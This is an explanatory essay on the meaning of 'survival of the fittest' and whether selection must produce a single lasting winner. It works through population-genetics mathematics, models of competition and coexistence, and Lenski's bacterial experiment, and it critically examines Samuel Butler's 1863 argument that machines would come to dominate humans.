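# Does "survival of the fittest" mean that something will always dominate? Selection in biology, technology and AI

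## What "survival of the fittest" says, and what "dominate" could mean

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in 1864 as a name for natural selection, the change that occurs in a population because variants with different heritable traits leave different numbers of descendants. People now also apply the phrase to firms, technologies and artificial intelligence (AI), often to predict that some competitor must end up dominating the rest because the fittest survive. Most of this prediction does not come from Darwin, and identifying the part that does requires knowing what the phrase means and the different things people call dominance.

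### The phrase

Spencer introduced the expression in an instalment of his *Principles of Biology*, five years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, as an equivalent of Darwin's "natural selection". Alfred Russel Wallace, who had independently worked out much the same theory, did a good deal to make the expression famous. In a letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866, Wallace complained that intelligent readers kept taking "selection" literally and concluding that the theory needed an intelligent chooser. He blamed Darwin's habit of writing about Nature as if she had preferences and aims, and urged him to adopt Spencer's wording. He added that, even on the metaphor's own terms, Nature "does not so much select special variations, as exterminate the most unfavourable ones".

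A process that removes the worst can leave many survivors. Wallace uses "fittest" as a plural, in contrast with "those who were less fit", and nowhere in his letter does he suggest a contest with a single winner. In ordinary English a superlative tends to refer to one best thing, which probably caused some of the later confusion.

Darwin replied on 5 July 1866 that the expression was excellent but awkward, because one can hardly write that survival of the fittest preserves a variation, as one can of natural selection. He also thought "natural selection" was too widely used to withdraw, and joked that its fate would now depend on the survival of the fittest. In the fifth edition of the *Origin*, in 1869, he kept "natural selection" but added Spencer's phrase to the heading of the fourth chapter and at thirteen places in the text.

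By "the fittest" all three men meant the organisms best suited to their circumstances. Readers have often taken the word to mean the strongest or the healthiest, as the Darwin Correspondence Project notes in *Survival of the fittest*. As early as 1871 the theologian James Martineau read the phrase as "survival of the better", and Spencer had to defend it the following year. Modern biologists define a variant's fitness as the expected rate at which it leaves copies or descendants in a given environment, compared with its rivals. Survival matters only as far as it contributes to that rate, so a powerful, long-lived animal that can leave no young has a fitness of zero. Fitness also depends on the environment. In a dark cave, a fish without eyes may well be fitter than a sighted relative, which spends energy growing organs it cannot use, but in a sunlit river the sighted fish is fitter. A parasite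 that spreads is also fit, because fitness does not measure merit.

### The charge of tautology

Wallace recommended the phrase partly because he thought natural selection, properly understood, was a "self evident" principle that nobody could deny. Critics have since treated this self-evidence as a flaw. If the fittest are by definition the organisms that survive and reproduce, then "survival of the fittest" means "those that survive, survive", which would be true whatever the world was like, and so explains nothing about it.

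The usual reply is that fitness is a propensity, meaning an organism's disposition to leave a certain number of descendants rather than the number it actually leaves. In the same way, a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Susan Mills and John Beatty defended this view in 1979, as Sober (2001) recounts in *Two Faces of Fitness*. Suppose lightning kills one of two identical twins before it breeds, while the other has offspring. If fitness were actual reproductive success, the survivor would have been fitter. On the propensity view, the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky, so even the fittest organism can fail by chance.

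A variant can have more expected offspring than its rival and still be more likely than not to die out. Suppose each individual of variant A leaves four offspring with probability one half and none otherwise, while each individual of variant B always leaves exactly one. The expected number for A is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, twice that of B, so A is fitter by that standard. Yet a single A has an even chance of leaving no offspring. If its descendants face the same odds independently, the probability *q* that its line eventually dies out is the smallest solution of *q* = ½ + ½*q*⁴, or about 54 per cent, whereas the line of B never dies out.

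Such examples raise some doubt about the definition itself. Sober reports that the two philosophers who had championed the propensity interpretation became critics of it ten years later and asked, among other things, why fitness should concern a single generation. In *The Unity of Fitness*, Abrams (2009) also discusses the argument that expected number of offspring cannot define fitness in every context. These disputes are about the right formula for fitness and don't change the role of chance.

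Even with the propensity reply, the phrase "survival of the fittest" alone is still close to a truism rather than a law of nature, since it means only that a variant with better prospects will probably do better. The empirical claims are about which traits improve those prospects, in which environment, and whether offspring inherit the traits.

### From selection to a winner

Spencer's phrase leaves out inheritance, and Wallace came close to noticing this. He pointed out to Darwin that "natural selection" was used in two senses, sometimes for the preservation of favourable variations and sometimes for the change that this preservation produces. "Survival of the fittest" describes only the preservation. Darwin found the criticism unanswerable. Suppose a storm kills the weaker half of a flock of sparrows. If their weakness was caused by a bad nesting site rather than inherited, the next generation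 will be no hardier than the last, even though the fittest survived.

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the requirements their standard form. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, found three principles in Darwin's scheme, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
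- Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other. In the 1970 wording the resemblance is in fitness itself, that is, in how much each contributes to future generations; in a version of 1985 it is in traits.

Lewontin in 1985 called the three conditions (variation, heredity and differential fitness) both necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. A textbook chapter that quotes him, *Evolution and Natural Selection*, recommends reading the summary as a conditional: if a trait meets the three conditions, then one may expect it to evolve. The conditions are not specific to plants or animals, so people can ask whether firms or machines meet them, though researchers disagree about AI systems. The conditions imply that the make-up of the population will change, but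 not that there will be a winner, or where or whether the change will stop.

The popular argument needs a good deal more than that. People seldom spell it out, but it seems to run roughly as follows:

1. Competitors differ in fitness.
2. The fitter displace the less fit.
3. So in the end only one remains.
4. The one that remains stays on top.
5. The same holds for machines.

Lewontin's conditions cover step 1 and, where the differences are heritable, a good part of step 2, though only as a tendency, because chance also affects the outcome. Step 3 requires the further assumptions that the competitors all need the same thing and that one of them is the best at getting it in every place and at every level of abundance. Step 4 assumes that the environment doesn't change and that no better competitor appears. Step 5 is an argument from analogy, so it can be no stronger than the likeness between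 machines and organisms in the respects that matter.

Part of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity in its conclusion. "Some entity will always dominate" can mean that at every time there is something on top. It can also mean that there is one thing which is on top at every time. The oldest living person shows the difference. At every moment somebody holds that title (ignoring ties), and nobody has ever kept it for long. A logician would write the two claims with the same symbols in a different order:

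- For every time *t* there is some *x* such that *x* is on top at *t*.
- There is some *x* such that for every time *t*, *x* is on top at *t*.

If one thing is always on top, then something is always on top. The reverse does not follow, because different things can lead at different times, and to assume it does is an elementary fallacy about the order of "every" and "some". People who fear or hope for a lasting winner usually mean something slightly weaker, that from some date onward one competitor will lead for good. That does not follow either, since the lead could keep changing.

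Something is always on top, with or without natural selection, because any finite list of competitors, ranked by any measure, has a first place or a tie for it. This would be true even if the ranking were drawn by lot every day. Being first also doesn't imply a large lead. The oldest person alive may be only a few weeks older than the next oldest, and nobody would say that he or she dominates the very old.

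### Three senses of dominance

Even with the timing settled, "dominate" can mean at least three things: being the most numerous (prevalence), holding most of some resource or market (share), or being able to decide what happens to the others (control). Humans, the usual example of a dominant species, do very differently on the three.

They do poorly on prevalence. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) compiled a census of living matter from hundreds of earlier studies, and note that nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, outnumber any other group of animals. But nematodes make up only about 1 per cent of animal biomass.

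Humans make up a tiny share of all biomass but a large share of mammal biomass. Bar-On and colleagues measured biomass by the carbon it contains and put the total at about 550 gigatonnes. Plants account for about 450 of these and humans for about 0.06, or roughly one part in nine thousand. A single species of Antarctic krill accounts for about 0.05. Among mammals, livestock account for about 0.1 gigatonnes and all wild species together for about 0.007, so humans and their livestock make up some 96 per cent of mammal biomass. Humans alone make up a little over a third. The paper correctly uses "dominate" of plants for their mass, of insects for their number of species, and of humans and livestock for their share of mammal biomass.

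This lead among mammals is also recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s (total body mass, not carbon alone), roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals have since reached about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where the study's lead author works, puts the remaining wild mammals at about 60 million tonnes.

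Most people mean control when they call humans dominant. People decide which animals breed and which forests stand. *Holistic understanding of contemporary ecosystems requires integration of data* conservatively estimates that human activity has significantly modified 29 per cent of the world's land surface. Bar-On and colleagues attribute a roughly fivefold fall in the mass of marine mammals to whaling and other hunting at sea, and suggest that the Earth carried about twice its present plant biomass before civilisation began. They acknowledge that the figures for the distant past are uncertain, but there is little doubt that both masses fell. Human control is uneven, though. Governments and farmers can decide how many cattle there will be next year, but they have no comparable control over the number of nematodes.

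Cattle show how widely the three senses of "dominate" can differ. Livestock together weigh over 50% more than all humans, and cattle are among the most abundant large animals that have ever lived. Biologists would count them as extremely successful, since fitness means only leaving many descendants, yet cattle have no control over their own future or anyone else's. Fitness directly affects prevalence, and often share too, because a variant that multiplies tends to use more of the resources it lives on. It has no such connection with control. A species may gain control through traits that also made it fit, as humans presumably did, but that depends on the particular traits and doesn't follow from being the "fittest".

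### Butler's machines

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, appears to have been the first person to apply this argument to machines. The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863, before Spencer had coined his phrase.

Butler began with a comparison of speeds. From the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, machinery had advanced at a pace that made the animal and vegetable kingdoms look almost stationary. People were adding to its powers daily, and were beginning to supply the self-regulation that would one day be to machines what intellect is to human beings. Machines would therefore succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth", and Butler thought the date the only open question. He even had a small case of step 3. Watches had developed out of the cumbrous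 clocks of the thirteenth century, and might in time replace clocks altogether, leaving the watch as the sole survivor of its line. (Clocks, as it happens, are still here.)

By supremacy Butler meant control, and he did not suggest that machines need to outnumber people. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be comfortable enough. But he also wrote that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection does for living things, and that machines would depend on people to reproduce until they developed their own means of doing so, which he could hardly imagine. By that account, the machines of 1863 were in the position of the dog, because people chose which of them to copy.

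Butler answered that the people doing the choosing were losing their freedom to choose. More of them every day, he said, spent their lives tending machines or improving them. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, the servitude had begun. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant seriously. Either way, his argument here is that people depend on machines too much to give them up. That could be true even if the machines had never competed with anything, so it would need its own evidence, whatever one concludes about the survival of the fittest.

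## How selection can leave a single winner

The third step of the popular argument, that only one competitor remains in the end, is true in some populations. Biologists call it fixation when one variant has replaced all others in a population. A small but steady advantage can be enough to cause this, and the calculation that shows it is the best support for reading "survival of the fittest" as a prediction of a sole survivor.

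### A constant advantage

Take a population of two variants, A and B, that breed once a generation and produce exact copies of themselves. Each B leaves *w* descendants on average. Each A leaves *w*(1 + *s*), where *s* is A's relative advantage, so *s* = 0.10 means 10 per cent more descendants. If there are now *a* individuals of A and *b* of B, the ratio between them in the next generation will be

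*aw*(1 + *s*) / *bw* = (*a*/*b*)(1 + *s*).

The *w* cancels, so the ratio of A to the other variant grows by a factor of 1 + *s* in every generation. A hard winter that halves the offspring of both variants affects the size of the population but not this factor. After *t* generations, the ratio has grown by a factor of (1 + *s*)ᵗ. However small *s* is, as long as it stays above zero, (1 + *s*)ᵗ eventually exceeds any given number, and A's share approaches 100 per cent.

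Suppose A starts at 1 per cent of the population, a ratio of 1 to 99. To reach 99 per cent, a ratio of 99 to 1, the ratio must grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. This takes *t* = ln 9,801 / ln(1 + *s*) generations, which is about 97 for *s* = 0.10 and about 924 for *s* = 0.01. A's share grows fastest in the middle of this period. With the 10 per cent advantage, A goes from a quarter of the population to three quarters in about 23 of the 97 generations. If A has the same advantage but starts at one in a million, which is ten thousand times rarer, it reaches 99 per cent in about 194 generations, only twice as long.

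The same result holds for any number of variants. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina, 2026) shows that when competitors have fixed growth rates, each slower one's share, relative to that of the fastest, shrinks exponentially towards zero. The competitors don't have to attack one another, or even meet, for this to happen. Meanwhile, the population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness among the competitors, which is the simplest reading of what the statistician Ronald Fisher called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The rise stops when only the fittest is left, because then there is no variance.

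### What the calculation assumes

The model's conclusion is as strong as the popular argument needs, but it depends on four assumptions:

- A's advantage stays the same however common A becomes, and in every place and season.
- One shared limit holds down the total, so that more of A means less of B.
- No new variant appears while A is spreading.
- The population is so large that average numbers of offspring are a safe guide to actual ones.

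Without a limit on the total, a variant can lose share while its numbers grow. Suppose A and B start with equal numbers, and A grows by 20 per cent a year and B by 10 per cent. After a century there are about 83 million times as many As as at the start, and B's share is below 0.02 per cent, but the number of Bs has also grown nearly 14,000-fold. *Struggle for Existence* (Karev and Berezovskaya, 2018) argues that unlimited exponential growth therefore can't justify Darwinian evolution mathematically, since the fittest takes over only if every variant grows for ever.

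Limiting total growth doesn't always leave a single winner, as their own alternative shows. In one version of the logistic model, a standard description of growth in a confined space, every variant slows down in proportion to the room that remains, and all of them stop growing when the space is full. If two variants each start at 1 per cent of capacity and one grows twice as fast as the other, they end at about 90 and 10 per cent and stay there. This is a counterexample to the idea that crowding must produce a sole survivor, but it probably describes few organisms, because it requires that no individuals die once the space is full, or that each variant exactly replaces its own dead. If deaths continue and the faster breeder fills more of the vacancies, selection resumes, and Karev and Berezovskaya prove that the fittest does take over in a version of the model with separate birth and death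 rates. A single winner also requires that the variants share the same limit, which they may not do when they depend on several resources.

New variants affect the outcome of selection more than its early stages. In a species with a generation of 25 years, the 924 generations needed with a 1 per cent advantage take about 23,000 years, long enough for a third variant, better than A, to arise. It would then start replacing A before A had finished replacing B. Even if A did reach fixation, it would stay fixed only until a better variant arose.

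### How chance removes the fit

A mutation typically starts as a single copy, so the assumption of a large population fails for every new variant when it first appears. Even in a large population, the fate of that copy depends on the luck of one individual and its few descendants.

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the risk in 1927. His model, which the University of British Columbia's *Probabilistic Model* explains for students, is about a population of constant size, in which individuals leave one descendant each on average, while carriers of the new variant leave 1 + *s*. The actual number varies from carrier to carrier according to a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events. If *P* is the probability that the new line never dies out, then it must satisfy

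1 − *P* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*P*).

The left side is the chance that the line dies out. The right side is the equivalent chance that the first carrier has no descendant whose own line lasts. For small *s*, the solution is close to 2*s*, which is Haldane's approximation.

A newcomer with a 10 per cent advantage therefore survives only about 20 per cent of the time by the approximation, or 17.6 per cent by the exact equation. With a 1 per cent advantage, it survives about 2 per cent of the time. Extinction usually happens early. A single carrier with the 10 per cent advantage has a one-in-three chance of leaving no descendants, and three quarters of such lines die out within ten generations.

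In *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2020), Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues prove a more general version of the formula for large populations and moderately strong selection. A fit newcomer's chance of taking over is 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring. That variance is close to 1 in Haldane's case. If it is 4, because a few individuals have most of the offspring, the chance is a quarter of Haldane's figure.

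The risk of dying out by chance falls quickly as the number of carriers grows. Ten independent carriers with the 10 per cent advantage all fail to leave a lasting line about 14 per cent of the time, and fifty carriers all fail less than once in ten thousand. In the earlier example, A began at 1 per cent of a large population, so it was already past most of this risk. If the same mutation keeps recurring, chance mostly delays its spread, since on average about the sixth appearance will succeed. But a variant that arises only once may well be lost, even if it is the fittest ever to appear in its population.

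Chance can also produce a winner that isn't the fittest. In a finite population with no differences in fitness and no new variants, some lines die out in every generation, and eventually everyone alive descends from a single ancestor. Each of the *N* original individuals has a 1-in-*N* chance of being that ancestor. The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1962) calculated the probability that a variant will take over a finite population when selection is also at work. By his method, a newcomer with a 1 per cent disadvantage in a population of 100 asexual organisms still takes over about three times in a thousand, compared with ten in a thousand for a newcomer that is no worse than the rest. In a population of 1,000, the same disadvantage makes a takeover practically impossible. Selection is therefore a better guide to the outcome in large populations than in small ones.

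### When growth is not exponential

Chance makes the fittest variant less certain to win. A different law of growth can prevent it from winning, even in an infinite population with one shared limit and no new variants.

Constant fitness implies that individuals reproduce without help or hindrance from others of their own kind. A variant with twice as many members then has twice as many offspring, and it grows exponentially when nothing holds it back. Darwin relied on this when he derived the struggle for existence from the "high geometrical powers of increase" of living things. Chemists and biologists who study the origin of life have had to consider other possibilities, because some self-copying molecules don't multiply in that way. They write the growth of a type of molecule as

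d*x*/d*t* = *k*·*x*ᵖ,

where *x* is the amount of the type, *k* measures how good it is at copying itself, and the exponent *p* describes how its growth depends on its own abundance. Exponential growth is the case *p* = 1.

The chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster showed in the 1970s that the exponent affects which competitors survive. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry studied exponents below 1 from 1989, and *From Replicators to Reproducers* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1997) uses the equation to distinguish three outcomes. If the total is fixed, every competitor survives when *p* is below 1, only the fittest survives when *p* = 1, and the survivor tends to be whichever became common first when *p* is above 1. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (Kamimura and Kaneko, 2017) calls these survival of everyone, of the fittest and of the first.

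One line of algebra gives all three. Imagine the competitors in a vessel with an outflow that removes every type at the same rate *φ* per molecule and keeps the total at 1, so that each *x* is a share. Type *i* then changes at the rate *k*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵖ − *φx*ᵢ. Dividing by *x*ᵢ gives its growth per molecule:

*k*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵖ⁻¹ − *φ*.

Since *φ* is the same for both types, the type with the larger *kx*ᵖ⁻¹ increases relative to the other. At *p* = 1 the *x* drops out and only *k* matters, as in the first calculation.

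At *p* = 2, each type's growth per molecule, before the outflow, is *k* times *x*. If an incumbent with *k* = 1 holds 99 per cent of the total and a newcomer with *k* = 2 holds 1 per cent, the newcomer's growth per molecule is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 and the incumbent's is 1 × 0.99 = 0.99. The newcomer loses, even though it is twice as good at copying. To win, it would have to start with more than a third of the total, the share at which 2*x* equals 1 − *x*. Starting at 1 per cent, it would have to be more than 99 times as good as the incumbent.

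At *p* = ½, rarity is an advantage, because the growth rate is now *k* divided by the square root of the share *x*. A newcomer half as good as the incumbent, with *k* = 0.5 and a share of 1 per cent, grows at 0.5/0.1 = 5, against about 1 for the incumbent. It spreads until the two rates are equal, when the incumbent has 80 per cent of the resource and the newcomer 20. The incumbent still dominates by share, but it never eliminates the newcomer.

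The same rule gives the final share of a newcomer that starts at 1 per cent for other exponents:

| Exponent *p* | Newcomer twice as good | Newcomer half as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

The fittest-wins result is a fair approximation when growth is nearly exponential (*p* close to 1) and the differences in quality are large. At *p* = 0.9 the worse type then survives only as a trace, which chance would soon remove in a small population. At *p* = 1.1 a newcomer twice as good as the incumbent needs a starting share of only about 0.1 per cent to win, but one that is only 1 per cent better needs to start with nearly half the total.

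"Better" here means having a higher *k*, which isn't quite the same as being fitter. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001) point out in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* that the true measure of fitness in a given situation is the current growth rate per individual. By this measure, the incumbent at *p* = 2 is fitter than its rival while it is common, but it would be less fit if the shares were reversed. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. The fitter type gains share at every moment under all three laws, but the same type is fitter whatever the shares only at *p* = 1. People who expect "the fittest" to win usually have such a fixed ranking in mind.

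### Where the other two laws apply

In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski observed growth with an exponent below 1 (*p* = ½) in the laboratory, in short DNA-like strands that copy themselves without enzymes. Each strand serves as a template for its copy, and the two tend to stick together afterwards. A paired strand can't be copied until it comes loose. When strands are plentiful, nearly all of them are paired, and both the number of free strands and the rate of copying rise only with the square root of the total.

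But slower growth alone doesn't protect the rare type. Meszéna and Szathmáry show that its protection depends on which strands pair with each other. If each type pairs only with its own kind, a common type slows its own growth while a rare one can still grow. If all types pair indiscriminately, crowding slows them equally, and the type with the highest *k* replaces the rest, as it does under exponential growth. By the same reasoning, a head start at *p* = 2 is decisive only when the members of a type help their own kind more than they help their rivals.

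Karev and Berezovskaya raise the more basic objection that the equation departs from the Darwinian result only where it becomes unrealistic. When *p* is below 1, growth per molecule rises to infinity as a type becomes rare, so no type can die out. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) supports this objection. It models the pairing and separation of strands directly instead of assuming an exponent. In this model, a very rare strand seldom meets a partner, so it grows exponentially at a finite rate. If that rate is too low, the established types keep it from spreading. Many types can still coexist, but "survival of everybody" is an exaggeration.

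Kovács and colleagues also added one competitor whose strands don't pair up again after separating, so crowding doesn't slow it down and it grows exponentially. All further growth in the total came from this competitor, while the amounts of the other types stayed the same. In a crowded environment it could become by far the most abundant type even if it copied itself more slowly than its rivals. Random fluctuations might then eliminate the rivals, leaving it as the sole survivor.

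Exponents above 1 arise when reproduction requires more than one individual. If a molecule needs a second molecule of its own type to help copy it, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the amount, which gives *p* = 2. *The monetary growth order* (2012) notes that the mathematician Vito Volterra made a similar point in 1938 about sexual species, since males and females have to find each other. The paper also mentions the origin of the genetic code as a suggested case of selection that happened once and for all, because the most common version won.

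Karev and Berezovskaya object to this law too, because without a limit it leads to an infinite population in a finite time. With *k* = 1 and a starting amount of 1, *x* becomes infinite at *t* = 1. The objection has less force here than against exponents below 1, because Kamimura and Kaneko's version fixes the total. Nothing becomes infinite, and a type that fills the vessel still keeps out a better newcomer.

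"The fittest wins", where the fittest means the best copier, holds in one of the three cases, when growth is close to exponential. This is roughly how organisms grow in number when they reproduce independently of one another. Above *p* = 1 there is also a single winner, but it may have won because of an early lead, so finding only one variant in a population isn't good evidence that it was the best. The growth law has to be established separately for each kind of competitor, including products that benefit from increasing returns and AI systems whose progress might speed up further progress.

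## Why competitors often coexist or take turns

When one variant has a constant advantage and the same factor limits them all, that variant replaces the rest. Most rivals in nature share only some of their limits. Two kinds of finch may eat many of the same seeds while one of them also catches insects, so an extra finch takes more food from its own kind than from the other. The outcome then depends on how much their needs overlap as well as on which is the better competitor.

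### Two species with partial overlap

The American scientist Alfred Lotka and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra independently developed the standard model of this situation in the 1920s and early 1930s. They took the logistic model, in which growth slows as a habitat fills up, and added a term for the other species. If *A* and *B* are the numbers of the two species, then

d*A*/d*t* = *r*₁*A*(1 − (*A* + *αB*)/*K*₁)

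d*B*/d*t* = *r*₂*B*(1 − (*B* + *αA*)/*K*₂).

Each *r* is a species' growth rate when it has plenty of room. Each *K*, the carrying capacity, is the number that the habitat can support when the species has it to itself. The coefficient *α* measures competition between the species: one member of the other species takes up *α* times as much room as one of its own. (The full model allows a different *α* in each direction.)

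Suppose the habitat could support 100 of A alone or 80 of B alone. If *α* = 0.5, growth stops when *A* + 0.5*B* = 100 and *B* + 0.5*A* = 80, which gives 80 of A and 40 of B. The populations return to this state after a disturbance. If a disease kills nearly all the Bs, A rises to 100 and takes up only 50 of B's 80 places, so B has room to grow again. If A becomes rare instead, B rises to 80 and takes up only 40 of A's 100 places, so A also recovers. Ecologists call this coexistence, meaning that several competitors persist because each recovers when it becomes rare.

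If *α* = 0.9, 100 As take up the equivalent of 90 places, and B has only 80, so a few Bs can't establish themselves. But 80 Bs take up only 72 of A's 100 places, so a few As can multiply. A therefore excludes B, even if B was there first.

If *α* = 1.5, each species at its full population takes up more than all of the other's room, so whichever established itself first keeps the other out. In theory, the two could balance at 16 As and 56 Bs, but the slightest disturbance would lead to one species displacing the other. As with a growth exponent above 1, the better competitor can lose because it arrived late.

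In a 2000 review, the ecologist Peter Chesson gave the general rule that two competitors coexist when each limits itself more than it limits the other. An extra individual matters more to a species with a smaller capacity, so this rule isn't quite the same as *α* being below 1. The table shows how much one more individual lowers each species' growth rate per head, as a percentage of that species' maximum.

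| *α* | One more A lowers A's rate by | One more A lowers B's rate by | One more B lowers B's rate by | One more B lowers A's rate by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 80 of A and 40 of B |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.90 | A excludes B |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 1.50 | The established species wins |

At 0.9, A limits B slightly more than it limits itself, and that is enough to eliminate B. When *α* is the same in both directions, the weaker species survives as long as the stronger one's carrying capacity divided by its own is less than 1/*α*. Here that ratio is 100/80 = 1.25, which is below the limit of 2 when *α* = 0.5 but above the limit of about 1.11 when *α* = 0.9.

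A worse competitor can therefore be quite safe if it is different enough from the better one. This contradicts the popular argument's claim that only one competitor remains. It doesn't contradict the weaker claim that some competitor is always in the lead, since A still outnumbers B by two to one.

### Complete competitors and the plankton

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause tested these ideas in test tubes and published the results in 1934. Two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, each grew well alone on a diet of bacteria. When Gause put them together, one of them died out. In later experiments he paired the species that had died out with a third species, which could feed near the bottom of the tube, and both survived.

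Ecologists generalised such results into the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species competing for the same limited resource cannot coexist at constant numbers. They often credit it to Gause, although he never formulated it. Garrett Hardin gave the best-known version in 1960: "complete competitors cannot coexist".

The American ecologist David Tilman later explained that when species compete for a single limiting resource, the one that can survive on the lowest level of it wins. Each species uses up the resource until so little is left that its births only just replace its deaths. The species that needs the least therefore reduces the resource to a level too low to sustain its rivals. If one alga needs 2 micrograms of phosphate per litre to hold its numbers steady and another needs 5, the first wins, even if the second grows much faster when phosphate is plentiful. If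 a second nutrient is also scarce, both algae may persist, provided each needs less of one nutrient than the other does. "Fittest" here means needing the least of a scarce resource, and a different species can be fittest for each resource.

In 1961, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked why dozens of species of plant plankton can live together in the upper waters of a lake or sea. The water mixes constantly and they all need light and the same few nutrients, so the principle implies that only a handful should survive.

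Hutchinson suggested that conditions change before one species can finish excluding the others. This is plausible because a variant with a 10 per cent advantage needs about 97 generations to take over. For an alga that divides once a day, that takes a little more than three months, and by then the season has changed.

Changing seasons alone may only delay one species replacing the other. If species A's numbers relative to species B's grow tenfold every summer and shrink to a fifth every winter, the ratio still doubles every year, and A takes over. For both to survive in the long run, the changes must favour whichever species has become rare. Dormant spores can have this effect, because a rare species that is mostly dormant loses little in a bad season and gains a lot in a good one, when few of its own kind compete with it.

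Competition can also cause fluctuations by itself. In 1999 Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing showed that the populations of model species competing for three or more resources can rise and fall indefinitely, even in a constant environment, and that many more species than resources can then survive. This is consistent with the exclusion principle, which applies only to populations that settle at constant numbers.

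### Why no organism is best at everything

A single species could still displace all others if it used every resource best, in every season and place. The biologist Richard Law described an extreme version of such a species in 1979 and called it a Darwinian demon. It begins to reproduce as soon as it is born, produces unlimited offspring and never dies.

No organism is best at everything, because resources are finite and a body that suits one task tends to be worse at another. An animal can't use the same gram of fat to make eggs and to survive the winter. A tree that spends more energy growing a tall trunk has less left for seeds. Biologists call these constraints trade-offs. One species can still be better than another in every respect that matters in a particular place, but trade-offs make it unlikely to be better everywhere.

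A trade-off between competing and spreading can even save a species that loses every direct contest. In a simple model, a landscape is divided into patches, each with room for one species. Species A takes over any B patch it reaches, while B can settle only in empty patches. The population in each occupied patch dies out at a rate of 0.1 a year, whichever species it is. A spreads slowly, with each of its patches founding new ones at a rate of 0.2 a year when all the patches its colonists reach are open to them. A therefore settles at 1 − 0.1/0.2, or half the patches, whatever B does.

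B spreads at a rate of 0.8. If it holds a share *b* of the patches, its share stops changing when gains equal losses:

0.8(½ − *b*) = 0.1 + 0.2 × ½.

The left side is the rate at which a B patch starts new patches on empty ground. The right side is the rate at which B's patches die out plus the rate at which A takes them over. The solution is *b* = ¼, so B permanently holds a quarter of the landscape even though it never wins a contest with A. B would disappear if it spread at a rate below 0.4, or if A's patches stopped dying out, because A would then fill the landscape.

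### Lenski's bacteria

The microbiologist Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* seems to offer ideal conditions for a single winner, because the environment is simple, well mixed and the same every day. In 1988 he started twelve populations from one ancestral strain, each in its own shaken flask with glucose as the only added food. Every day his team moves 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria go through six to seven generations before the glucose runs out.

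Even so, one of the populations split into two types. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* reports that the researchers noticed the split by accident, because one strain formed large colonies on a plate and the other small ones. Both kept evolving, and neither eliminated the other.

*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) uses experiments and simulations to explain how this coexistence lasted for more than 14,000 generations. The flask starts each day with glucose as the only food, but bacteria that grow faster on glucose ferment more of it and excrete acetate, which is also food. These fast growers take longer to switch to acetate when the glucose is gone, so a strain that grows more slowly on glucose but switches quickly can live on the acetate they leave behind. When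 that strain is rare, it has a large supply of acetate almost to itself, but its members have to share the acetate as they become more common.

Such splits have happened too often to be a lucky accident. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced samples from all twelve populations every 500 generations and found that long-lasting coexistence had arisen in most of the populations. Other researchers took pairs of coexisting types and let one member of each pair evolve alone. The isolated type repeatedly split into two again.

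Such coexistence can end. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015) tracked 42 mutations in one of the twelve populations. Two lineages lived side by side for more than 6,000 generations, partly because being rare was an advantage. One of them then accumulated so many beneficial mutations that this advantage could no longer save the other. In terms of the two-species model, the ratio between the competitors had grown too large for their degree of overlap. Since 6,000 human generations would take about 150,000 years, "in the end only one remains" may be true of a population but still describe it poorly at most times.

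The same species can follow either course in a more natural setting. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* reports on *E. coli* that invaded the intestines of mice. In four mice without a resident strain, the invaders formed new types that coexisted for more than 6,000 generations. In three mice with a resident strain, one new variant after another swept through the invading population, which also acquired genes from other bacteria. Both courses involve natural selection, so the presence of selection isn't enough to predict which will occur.

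### Competition in a circle

In all these cases, we can say which competitor is better at a given task. But some groups cannot be ranked, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors.

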